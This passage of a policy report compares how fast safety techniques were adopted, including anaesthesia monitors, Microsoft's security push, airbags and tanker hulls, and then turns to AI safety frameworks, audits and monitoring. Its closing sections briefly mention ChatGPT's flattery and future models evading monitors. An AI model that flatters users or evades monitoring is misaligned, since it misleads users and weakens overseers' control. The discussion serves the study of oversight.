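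An insurer's discount or the threat of a lawsuit gives managers a reason to want fewer accidents, but it doesn't show them what causes accidents in their own workplace or which remedy their staff would accept. A champion collects evidence from inside the organisation, which colleagues find harder to dismiss than figures from elsewhere. The champion also has to find the money and persuade the people whose habits must change. Some champions prepare the remedy years before anyone asks for it, as Don Bateman did with the ground proximity warning system, so that it is ready when an accident or a scandal makes others willing to adopt it.

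### What studies of champions have found

Most measurements of champions' effects come from health care. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35 quantitative studies. Five of the seven that looked at whole organisations found that those with a champion took up more new practices or technology. The results for individuals were weaker. According to *Understanding the Nurse Champion Concept and the Training Initiatives for Nurse Champions*, a 2026 research plan that summarises the review, eight of 17 studies found that health workers used the innovation more, and three of six found that patients did better. A champion may therefore be better at getting a hospital to buy a device than at getting its staff to use it well.

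The same plan describes a 2018 review of 199 publications, which concluded that champions are necessary but not sufficient for success. The review based this on the finding that more than 80 percent of the studies named champions as a key factor. This is weak evidence that champions are necessary, because the reviewers picked publications about champions and did not count projects that succeeded without one.

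It is also unclear what the studies measured. Most studies in the review by Santos and colleagues recorded only whether a champion was present. *A conceptual model to guide research on the activities and effects* of champions points out that the label covers nurses, computer specialists and senior executives, who have very different powers. People may also start calling a colleague a champion only after the project has worked.

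The engineer who develops a safeguard can rarely stop a product for it, so a champion's power matters a great deal for safety. *Raising Radicals*, a study of large American companies, found that champions included top managers as well as people below them. Top managers tended to champion ventures that were expensive and visible, or that set a new direction for the firm.

### Monitoring in anaesthesia

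A patient under general anaesthesia often can't breathe unaided, so a fault in the oxygen supply can cause brain damage within minutes. Until the 1960s, anaesthetists monitored patients with a blood pressure cuff, a heart trace and a stethoscope, as Islam and Auerbach explain in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*. More devices appeared over the next two decades, but each doctor decided which to use.

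In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, borrowed a method from the study of aviation accidents. His team asked anaesthetists to describe mistakes and equipment faults they had seen, including those that harmed nobody. Their 1978 study covered 359 preventable incidents, 82 percent of which they attributed to human error. In typical incidents, a breathing tube came apart, or someone changed the wrong gas flow or picked up the wrong syringe. An alarm could catch several of these mistakes in time.

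Ellison Pierce, an anaesthetist at another Harvard hospital, had been collecting reports of accidents since 1962, when he had to give a lecture on them. He worried most about doctors mistakenly putting breathing tubes into the oesophagus. He spoke about the problem often, but the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) had no committee devoted to patient safety until the 1980s.

In April 1982 ABC television broadcast a programme warning that 6,000 patients a year would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia. Pierce, then the society's first vice president, used the programme to get a safety committee set up. In *Looking Back* (Pierce, 2007), he called the broadcast a watershed. He became president in October 1983, and the next year he and two colleagues invited about 50 specialists to Boston to discuss preventable accidents. A few of them stayed afterwards and agreed to create the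 Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

The foundation began work in October 1985. Eichhorn (2010) reports in *The APSF at 25 Pioneering Success in Safety, But Challenges Remain* that the ASA gave $100,000, and that the equipment maker Ohmeda and a foundation linked to another manufacturer, Puritan Bennett, matched it. Pierce kept the foundation independent so that it could act quickly and discuss accidents openly. Its board included doctors, nurses, insurers, regulators and manufacturers. It mailed its first newsletter to 45,000 people. The heads of both manufacturers became officers, although their industry stood to gain from any rule requiring more monitoring.

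Meanwhile, Harvard's malpractice insurer had begun asking whether the accidents were preventable. Anaesthetists made up 3 percent of the medical staff at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts. A committee under John Eichhorn, another Harvard anaesthetist, studied past claims and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of them.

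In 1985 the committee wrote a list of minimum requirements, which Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) set out in *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, which was not yet universal practice, since some still left patients on a ventilator while they took a break. Anaesthetists also had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The hospitals needed alarms for disconnected breathing systems and an oxygen analyser on every machine.

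The committee chose to call these rules "standards" rather than guidelines. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) explains that a doctor who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient would be sure to lose a malpractice case. Courts' respect for custom had protected manufacturers of table saws without a brake, but here the profession changed the custom, so the threat of being sued gave doctors a reason to adopt the technique.

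Eichhorn was also secretary of a standards committee that Pierce had started at the ASA, and he brought the Harvard rules to the committee before they were published. The ASA adopted similar standards in October 1986. The vote was easy, partly because most anaesthetists already did much of what the standards required.

The new standards encouraged but did not require pulse oximetry. A pulse oximeter measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a finger and detecting how much gets through. Without one, an anaesthetist had to notice the patient changing colour. The Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi developed the method in the mid-1970s, but *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* notes that Japanese companies failed to see how much the market would depend on the American safety movement. The American company Nellcor sold a well-designed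 version in the 1980s.

The ASA waited until more hospitals could get pulse oximeters before requiring them in 1989. Pierce's organised campaign had begun about seven years earlier, which was about seven years after the first pulse oximeters. Insurers also helped. A Louisiana insurer made oximeters compulsory in return for a 20 percent discount, and one in Kansas gave 25 percent off to anaesthetists who agreed to follow the standards, according to APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*.

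### How much the monitors achieved

Harvard anaesthetists' malpractice premiums fell by 33 percent in 1989 and by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991. *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reports that the Harvard insurer cut its rating for anaesthetists from five times that of the lowest-risk doctors to three times, so a general fall in malpractice costs can't explain all of the decline. Another Massachusetts insurer received 27 major claims for oxygen deprivation in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988.

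The accident counts are less conclusive. Eichhorn examined about a million operations on fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988 and found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. Only one happened after the standards took effect in mid-1985, but that period included only about a quarter of the operations. Even if the standards had made no difference, there would have been roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing so few accidents in it. Eichhorn, who was not neutral because he had chaired the committee that wrote the standards, also judged that monitoring would have prevented most of the earlier accidents.

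The sceptics' best evidence came from a randomised trial that compared surgery with and without pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients. The oximeters detected more episodes of low oxygen, but deaths and complications did not measurably differ between the groups. A large effect on common complications is therefore unlikely. The trial provides little evidence about catastrophes, because at Harvard's earlier accident rate a trial of that size had only about a one-in-four chance of including even one.

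Training and drugs were also improving. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates of about 5,000 American deaths a year from general anaesthesia in the 1970s and about half as many by the mid-1980s. Much of the fall may therefore have come before the national standards. Pierce believed that standards and monitors deserved considerable credit but admitted that the causes were "hotly debated". The campaign clearly spread the technique, but it is much less certain how many lives the technique saved.

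### Microsoft's security push

Microsoft had a small team working on safer code in early 2000, two years before its famous security campaign, as one of its leaders, Steve Lipner, told DevX. The team advised programmers one group at a time. Michael Howard, a team member, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but could never reach the whole company. Howard and a colleague, David LeBlanc, noticed that programmers kept asking the same questions, so they wrote a book of answers.

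In 2001 Microsoft's web server software was attacked by Code Red and then Nimda, two worms (programs that spread themselves between computers). After Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives to the software immediately. That autumn, after security staff had found serious bugs in .NET, a set of tools for programmers, Microsoft paused work on it to train everyone and look for more bugs. In December Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, and gave him a copy of the new book. Another executive, Craig Mundie, was already working on a company-wide plan. In January 2002 Gates told all employees that when they had to choose between new features and security, they should choose security.

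More than 8,500 engineers then stopped their normal work for two months to examine Windows code, which cost over $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. Work on Windows Server 2003 nearly stopped. Lipner and Howard (2005) write in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that this would have been much harder without active support from company leadership.

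The push became a permanent set of rules. Before writing a product, programmers had to work out what an attacker might want and how to stop them. They then had to scan the code with automated tools, review it by hand and feed it malformed data to see whether it broke. A separate security team reviewed the product before release, and engineers took new training every year. By March 2005 the rules covered about 90 percent of Microsoft's products, according to Howard in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005). The response time from Gates's memo was therefore about three years.

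In the first year after each system's release, Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, which had gone through most of the new process. Lipner and Howard, who ran the programme they were assessing, called the results encouraging but too early to be conclusive. A bulletin can cover one flaw or several, and outside researchers may have searched one product harder than the other.

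Attacks continued after the push. A Microsoft employee recalled in Threatpost's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security* that the Slammer and Blaster worms did far more damage in 2003 than Code Red had. The flaw that Blaster used was also in Windows Server 2003, even though engineers had just spent two months looking for such flaws. Most computers still ran older software, so the new rules took time to protect them.

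Microsoft broke up the central security group in 2014 and moved its staff into other divisions. The executive who designed the change insisted in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) that the company was not losing focus. But in 2024 a US government review of a Chinese break-in concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Even after a champion gets a practice adopted, later managers can let it weaken.

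### Whether the champions needed a crisis

Pierce had twenty years of files before the television programme, and Microsoft's security team had worked for about eighteen months before Code Red, but neither had yet changed the whole organisation. The losses made people with money and authority listen to them. Anaesthetists also faced financial pressure. APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* describes anaesthetists in California realising that they had to reduce their losses to remain insurable.

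Both champions would probably have made some progress even without the losses, since many anaesthetists were already buying monitors and Microsoft's team was already improving its products. But a national standard within three years of Pierce's presidency, or a two-month halt to work on Windows, is hard to imagine without those losses.

The losses alone would not have been enough either. Other medical specialties also faced expensive lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s, but anaesthetists were the first to adopt detailed national standards for what a doctor must do from minute to minute. If nobody at Microsoft had prepared the training, the worms might have led only to a hurried round of repairs. The two cases suggest that a crisis determines when an organisation will listen, and that what it does next depends on what the champion has prepared. This is only an impression, because it rests on two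 cases and both were successes.

### Safety teams at AI developers

Safety researchers inside AI companies have brought several techniques into use, including training with human feedback, Anthropic's classifiers, Google DeepMind's misuse probes and OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning. Commercial appeal, low cost, an earlier promise or an accident helped in each case, and none of the companies had to wait for a rival to agree. Technical papers rarely mention who argued for a technique inside the company, so it is hard to tell how much any one champion mattered.

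Staff have had less success when safety competed for scarce resources. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Scalable oversight was central to the team's work. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team.

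Champions who leave their company can gain more freedom, but they may also intensify the race between AI developers. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, partly to put more weight on safety. This gave them the authority to set a company's rules, but it also added a strong competitor to the industry.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) soon reported 1,324. The signers included Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately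 pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request was to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The modest request probably made it easier for so many people to sign, but it didn't require any employer to do anything differently the next day. Eichhorn's committee, by contrast, had given every anaesthetist a list of things to do at the next operation.

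In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws called on the developers to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing their work. Amodei also called for a slowdown that month, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

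David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry had bent regulation to its own advantage. A rich company can afford testing and lawyers more easily than a small one, but the waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic. Asking about motives is unlikely to settle the charge, because executives can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from rules that burden their rivals. The details of the bill, such as who chooses the evaluators and which companies it exempts, would be better evidence.

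The disagreement inside the companies has also grown sharper. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that delays a release can still use the model for its own research.

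### Champions in a race

People who build the models see problems before regulators do, understand better which safeguards are practical, and can often write the safeguards themselves. They are also hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A company would find it difficult to ignore employees who acted together in the same way over a safety demand.

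They also depend on the companies they are trying to change. Many own shares in their employer, and confidentiality rules limit what they can tell outsiders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a larger problem. Each developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but any one that slows down alone may fall behind. An employee who wins the argument inside one company can therefore lose it as soon as a competitor releases a better model.

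Pierce and Howard faced no such race. A hospital that bought pulse oximeters did not lose patients to one that hadn't. Microsoft dominated the market for desktop operating systems, so two months without new features cost it money but hardly threatened its lead. Anaesthetists also had a national society that could set one standard for the whole profession. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023 to share safety practices, but it can't compel them to adopt any. An agreement among rivals to slow their work could also raise problems under competition law, which may be one reason the employees' letter appealed to the government.

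The race is less of an obstacle to monitoring AI agents, because a monitor sets a company back far less than a pause does. Safety staff from several companies could write minimum requirements for monitoring, as Eichhorn's committee did, and publish them for courts and insurers to use. For scalable oversight, they first have to get the computing power and time to test a method, and OpenAI's team could not get enough of either, even with a public promise from the company.

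## How fast adoption followed, and which combinations of drivers were fastest

In fifteen cases with usable dates, adoption took a median of seven years after a driver appeared, ranging from less than a year to twenty years. This report has already discussed nine of these cases, from the railway coupler to the pulse oximeter. The other six involve cars, nuclear plants, websites, operating theatres, oil tankers and aircraft cockpits.

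### Six more cases

General Motors fitted front airbags to a small number of cars in the mid-1970s, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012). A 1984 federal rule required cars to protect people automatically, but carmakers could comply with seat belts that fastened themselves. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) explains that airbags won out over these belts because customers thought airbags were safer. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags, in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

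Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a nuclear plant will have a severe accident. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could cause one and add up their probabilities. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence damages the reactor about once in 100,000 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full assessment, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the method more credible, because the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors. Yet the commission waited until *Generic Letter 88-20*, in November 1988, to tell every plant to search for its own weaknesses. Its *Individual Plant Examination Program* (1997) summarised the results for the industry.

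Netscape, which made an early web browser, introduced encryption for websites in 1995. For twenty years, site owners usually had to buy a certificate and install it themselves. In December 2015 the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt began offering everyone free certificates and software to install them. Google's *HTTPS by default* (2025) reports that the encrypted share of pages opened in its browser rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020. Browser makers helped by labelling unencrypted sites as not secure.

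The surgical checklist requires an operating team to stop at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent in eight hospitals that introduced it. In July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they soon reported nearly universal use. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths or complications across 101 hospitals.

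A double hull puts a second steel wall between a tanker's oil and the sea. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It required double hulls on new tankers and banned older tankers without them from American waters in stages, most by 2010 and the last by 2015.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the quickest retrofit. Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act that November, and the FAA gave airlines until 9 April 2003 to install cockpit doors that could resist intruders and bullets. The Israeli airline El Al had used reinforced doors long before. A safety measure ordered quickly can still cause unforeseen harm, as it did in 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft.

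### The fifteen cases

The letters in the table stand for accidents (A), mandates (M), liability or insurance (L), falling cost or commercial benefit (C) and champions (P). An arrow marks an extended deadline. The sprinkler dates are the least precise, and mostly follow Gorham Dana's *Automatic Sprinkler Protection* (1919).

| Technique | First worked | Driver | Legal deadline | Nearly complete | Waiting time (years) | Response time (years) | Drivers | Source of dates |
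|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway couplers | 1874 | 1893 | 1898 → 1900 | 1900 | 19 | 7 | M, C, P | Invention & Technology |
| Air brakes on freight trains | 1887 | 1893 | 1898 → 1900 | 1910 | 6 | 17 | M, C, P | Usselman; Federal Railroad Administration |
| Sprinklers in mutually insured mills | 1874 | about 1885 | None | about 1900 | 11 | 15 at most | L | Dana |
| Ground proximity warning | early 1970s | 1974 | 1975 → 1976 | 1976 | under 5 | 2 | A, M, P | Flight Safety Foundation; FAA |
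| Pulse oximeters | about 1975 | 1982 | None | 1989 | 7 | 7 | L, P | Pierce; Eichhorn |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | 1975 | 1988 | 1992 | by 1997 | 13 | 9 at most | A, M | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Collision avoidance (TCAS II) | 1981 | 1987 | 1991 → 1993 | 1993 | 6 | 6 | A, M | Office of Technology Assessment; FAA |
| Driver airbags, new vehicles | about 1974 | 1991 | 1998 | 1998 | 17 | 7 | M, L, C | HLDI; Congress |
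| Double-hulled tankers | no firm date | 1990 | 2010, some 2015 | 2010 | – | 20 | A, M | Congress |
| British train protection (TPWS) | after 1995 | 1999 | 2004 | 2003 | under 5 | 4 | A, M, C | Railway Gazette; APM |
| Web encryption | 1995 | 2015 | None | about 2020 | 20 | 5 | C, P | Google |
| Reinforced cockpit doors | no firm date | 2001 | 2003 | 2003 | – | 1.4 | A, M | Congress; FAA |
| Positive Train Control | 2000, on Amtrak | 2008 | 2015 → 2020 | 2020 | 8 | 12 | A, M | Federal Railroad Administration |
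| Fuel-tank inerting | 2002 | 2008 | 2017 | 2017 | 6 | 9 | A, M, C | FAA |
| Surgical checklists, Ontario | 2009 | 2010 | None | 2010 | 1.5 | under 1 | M, P | Haynes and colleagues; Urbach and colleagues |

For tankers, fuel tanks and cockpit doors, the completion date is the legal deadline, which assumes that owners met it. The Navy's lemon juice is missing because its start date could be anywhere between 1747 and 1793. Microsoft's security rules are missing because they covered only one company.

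The median waiting time for the thirteen cases with a usable start date is seven years, with a range of one and a half to twenty years. Including double hulls and reinforced doors would raise the median to eight, because both existed long before anyone required them.

We can't predict how long the next technique will take from these fifteen cases, because they were chosen for their good records and leave out failures. The table-saw brake, for example, still isn't standard, so it has no response time to include. Within the sample, response times vary by a factor of more than ten, and a few simple explanations don't account for the variation.

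### Which drivers were fastest

| Group | Cases | Median response (years) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a mandate | 12 | 7 | under 1 to 20 |
| Without a mandate | 3 | 7 | 5 to 15 |
| With an accident | 8 | 7.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| Without an accident | 7 | 7 | under 1 to 17 |
| With falling cost | 6 | 7 | 4 to 17 |
| With a champion | 6 | 6 | under 1 to 17 |

No driver stands out as the fastest. The comparison between required and voluntary techniques is especially weak, because the table includes voluntary techniques only if they spread. Legislators also tend to step in when an industry has refused to act, so mandates tend to be used in the harder cases.

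Accidents and mandates together produced two of the three fastest responses, for cockpit doors and ground proximity warning, but also the slowest, for double hulls. The number of drivers doesn't help much to predict speed either, since freight-train air brakes had three and took seventeen years.

The dating rule also makes adoption look faster in the cases that began with an accident, because it counts from the law. Counting from the accident raises the median for those eight cases from 7.5 years to about 13. The times for cockpit doors and ground proximity warning barely change, but fuel-tank inerting goes from nine years to 21 because the FAA took twelve years after TWA 800 to write its rule.

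### What sets the response time

The five responses that took five years or less were also relatively easy to carry out. A hospital could start using a checklist without buying any equipment. A website needed a free certificate, and the work on a British train took one night in the depot. Airlines had to fit a door or a fairly simple warning device to a few thousand aircraft. In the slowest cases, shipyards had to replace whole tankers, or railroads had to equip about a million freight cars.

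Whether the technique was ready matters, though the effect isn't visible in the medians. Three techniques were unfinished when the law came (ground proximity warning, TCAS II and Positive Train Control), and their median response was six years, against seven for the rest. But industry missed the original deadline for all three. The only others to miss a deadline were the railroads of the 1890s, which had a working coupler and brake but faced a depression. Airlines met the deadline for cockpit doors, and British railways finished installing TPWS a few months early.

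Industries that missed their deadlines took between one and a half and two times as long as the law first allowed. Airlines had four years for TCAS II and took six, and railroads had about seven for Positive Train Control and took twelve. The extensions resulted partly from lobbying and partly from missing parts, crowded workshops and too few people to certify the work. Legislators who set a date for an unfinished technique should probably expect a similar overrun.

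Deadlines also reflect how urgent the danger seems. The FAA ordered reinforced cockpit doors and fuel-tank inerting for American airliners when both techniques already worked. It gave airlines about fifteen months from the rule for the doors and nine years for the tanks. Inerting equipment is harder to install, and the FAA also expected its costs to exceed its benefits, so the agency had little reason to take aircraft out of service early.

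The clearest difference in adoption speed is between retrofits and new equipment. The eight retrofits took a median of 6.5 years. Airbags took seven years to reach nearly all new vehicles, and about eighteen more to reach 95 percent of the vehicles on the road.

### Why safety features take decades to reach most cars

HLDI has measured this lag for many safety features. It combines registration counts for each vehicle model with records of whether a feature was standard, optional or unavailable on that model. For its 2012 forecasts, it assumed that Americans would keep buying 10 million new vehicles a year and scrapping old ones at the usual rate for their age. It then fitted a statistical model to past registrations and projected each feature's share.

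| Feature | First sold (model year) | Required on new vehicles by 2012 | Available on 95% of registered vehicles | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 1985 | No | 2015 | 30 |
| Driver airbags | 1984 | Yes | 2016 | 32 |
| Side airbags | 1995 | No | 2026 | 31 |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | Yes | 2029 | 34 |
| Forward collision warning | 2000 | No | 2049 | 49 |

The first four features each take about three decades to spread, whether or not the government required them. Early growth is slow because carmakers usually put new features on expensive models first. Side airbags took ten years to become available on a quarter of registered vehicles but only five more to reach half, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) reports that a feature needs another decade or more to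 get from 95 percent of vehicles to nearly all of them, because a few drivers rarely replace their cars.

These are forecasts, and the waits may turn out longer. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) forecasts that stability control will be available on 95 percent of registered vehicles in 2034, five years later than HLDI predicted in 2012. Part of the change comes from a new assumption that cars will last a little longer with each model year. A feature also counts as available if it was an option that the buyer declined. In 2023 automatic emergency braking was available on 36 percent of registered vehicles, but HLDI estimates that only 28 percent had it.

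HLDI also calculated that if every new vehicle had come with forward collision warning from 2013, the feature would have reached 95 percent in 2034 instead of 2049. A later study, HLDI (2015), found that a mandate from 2016 would bring the date forward by at most six years for the features it examined. A mandate helps less once carmakers are already adding a feature, and it doesn't change the cars already on the road, so even the 2013 mandate would have taken 21 years to reach 95 percent.

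Voluntary commitments can also speed adoption considerably. Carmakers promised IIHS and the federal regulator that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on most vehicles by 2022, and it was standard on 78 percent of 2023 models. HLDI expects 51 percent of registered vehicles to have it in 2028, compared with 76 percent for rear cameras, which the government has required since May 2018. The mandate explains only part of that gap, because rear cameras went on sale four years before automatic emergency braking. Headlights that turn with the steering wheel had neither a mandate nor a commitment, and IIHS reported in 2019 that their share was growing by only about one percentage point a year, although they reduce insurance claims.

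Independent crash ratings influence carmakers through their customers. The share of tested vehicles with a good rating has risen by an average of two percentage points a year in the frontal test that IIHS introduced in 1995, and by six points a year in a harder frontal test introduced in 2012. IIHS attributes the faster rise to the growing value of ratings in advertising. Better design tools could also explain some of the difference, and IIHS has an interest in crediting ratings because it runs the tests.

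### The spread of AI safety frameworks

Among AI safety measures, safety frameworks have the best-documented adoption dates. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025, ten months after the summit. That is 60 percent of the companies that had promised one.

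Progress since then is harder to measure because each count covers different companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed twelve frameworks in February 2026. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that five of nine leading developers had one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France had none.

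Most of this happened before legal duties took effect. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's rules until that August. If publication counts as adoption, the leading American developers finished adopting before the law required them to start, which would be faster than any case in the table.

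### Whether publishing a framework means adopting its safeguards

Publishing a safety framework is a poor measure of adoption if the company commits to little in it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best of its peers' practices on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

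Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which leaves the company free to decide later. Commitments this vague are hard to violate, which weakens SB 53's penalty for companies that violate their own frameworks. The frameworks also often don't make clear who makes the final decision, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

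Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. The Future of Life Institute also looked at some actual practices, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. Its seven reviewers gave no company an overall grade above C+. They found that almost no developer had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the grades are the reviewers' judgements. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the changes OpenAI made afterwards.

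The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of the new versions let a company relax its safeguards if competitors don't have similar ones. Adoption of a framework is easier to reverse than adoption of most equipment, because a developer can withdraw a safeguard by editing a document, while a railroad that had fitted couplers was unlikely to take them off again.

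Some frameworks have worked as intended. In 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their danger thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the report also notes that outsiders have made few checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because no standard audit exists. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites a study which found that companies had best kept their earlier voluntary promises on watermarking and similar labels, and had done worst on protecting model weights from theft.

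Ontario hospitals reported nearly universal use of checklists, but researchers detected no improvement in patient outcomes. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversation the checklist was meant to prompt. Nobody has comparable outcome data for AI frameworks, so the reasonable conclusion is that leading developers have adopted the document and an unknown share of the safeguards in it.

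Governments are only beginning to check compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, describing SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It argues that much depends on early decisions, such as how detailed a framework has to be, and that California needs to strengthen its capacity for testing and assessment.

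The European Commission has stronger powers, including demanding documents, testing models itself and requesting changes. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that the Commission must still work largely with companies' own decisions about what counts as safe and when to stop testing. Lena suggests a public list of these choices, so that each developer has to state which ones it made.

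### Response times and the pace of AI

AI developers can add safety techniques faster than airlines and carmakers can, because they run their most capable models on servers that they or their partners control. They can add a filter or a monitor for every user at once, without a recall, and remove it if it fails. OpenAI began to fix both ChatGPT's flattery and the gaps in its own monitoring within weeks. There are also only a handful of frontier developers to persuade.

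Open-weight models are an exception because developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded. An unsafe version can stay in use for years, like an old car without airbags.

Quick installation doesn't help if the technique isn't ready, and scalable oversight still isn't. Skilled people may also be scarce, as technicians were for TCAS II. AI companies will need auditors who understand frontier models, can keep secrets and don't depend on the company they are judging. Brundage and colleagues want to expand this profession quickly and propose an accreditation system to protect its quality.

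Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If an audit took three months and a developer released a major update every two months, each report would describe a system the company had already replaced. They therefore recommend combining occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

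A seven-year response would be very slow for AI. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI had just released the full version of GPT-2, which could write plausible paragraphs but often drifted off topic. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for some of them, at a cost that could be under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Airlines took two years to adopt ground proximity warning systems, and even that would span several generations of AI models. An airbag from 1998 still works in a crash today, but a monitor built for one AI model may miss the ways its successor evades detection, so developers may have to adopt the same kind of safeguard repeatedly.

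The White House Accord has the shortest timetable of any measure so far, with its first deadline about three months after signing. By then the six companies must also announce a plan for technical controls. But Stan notes that they have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.
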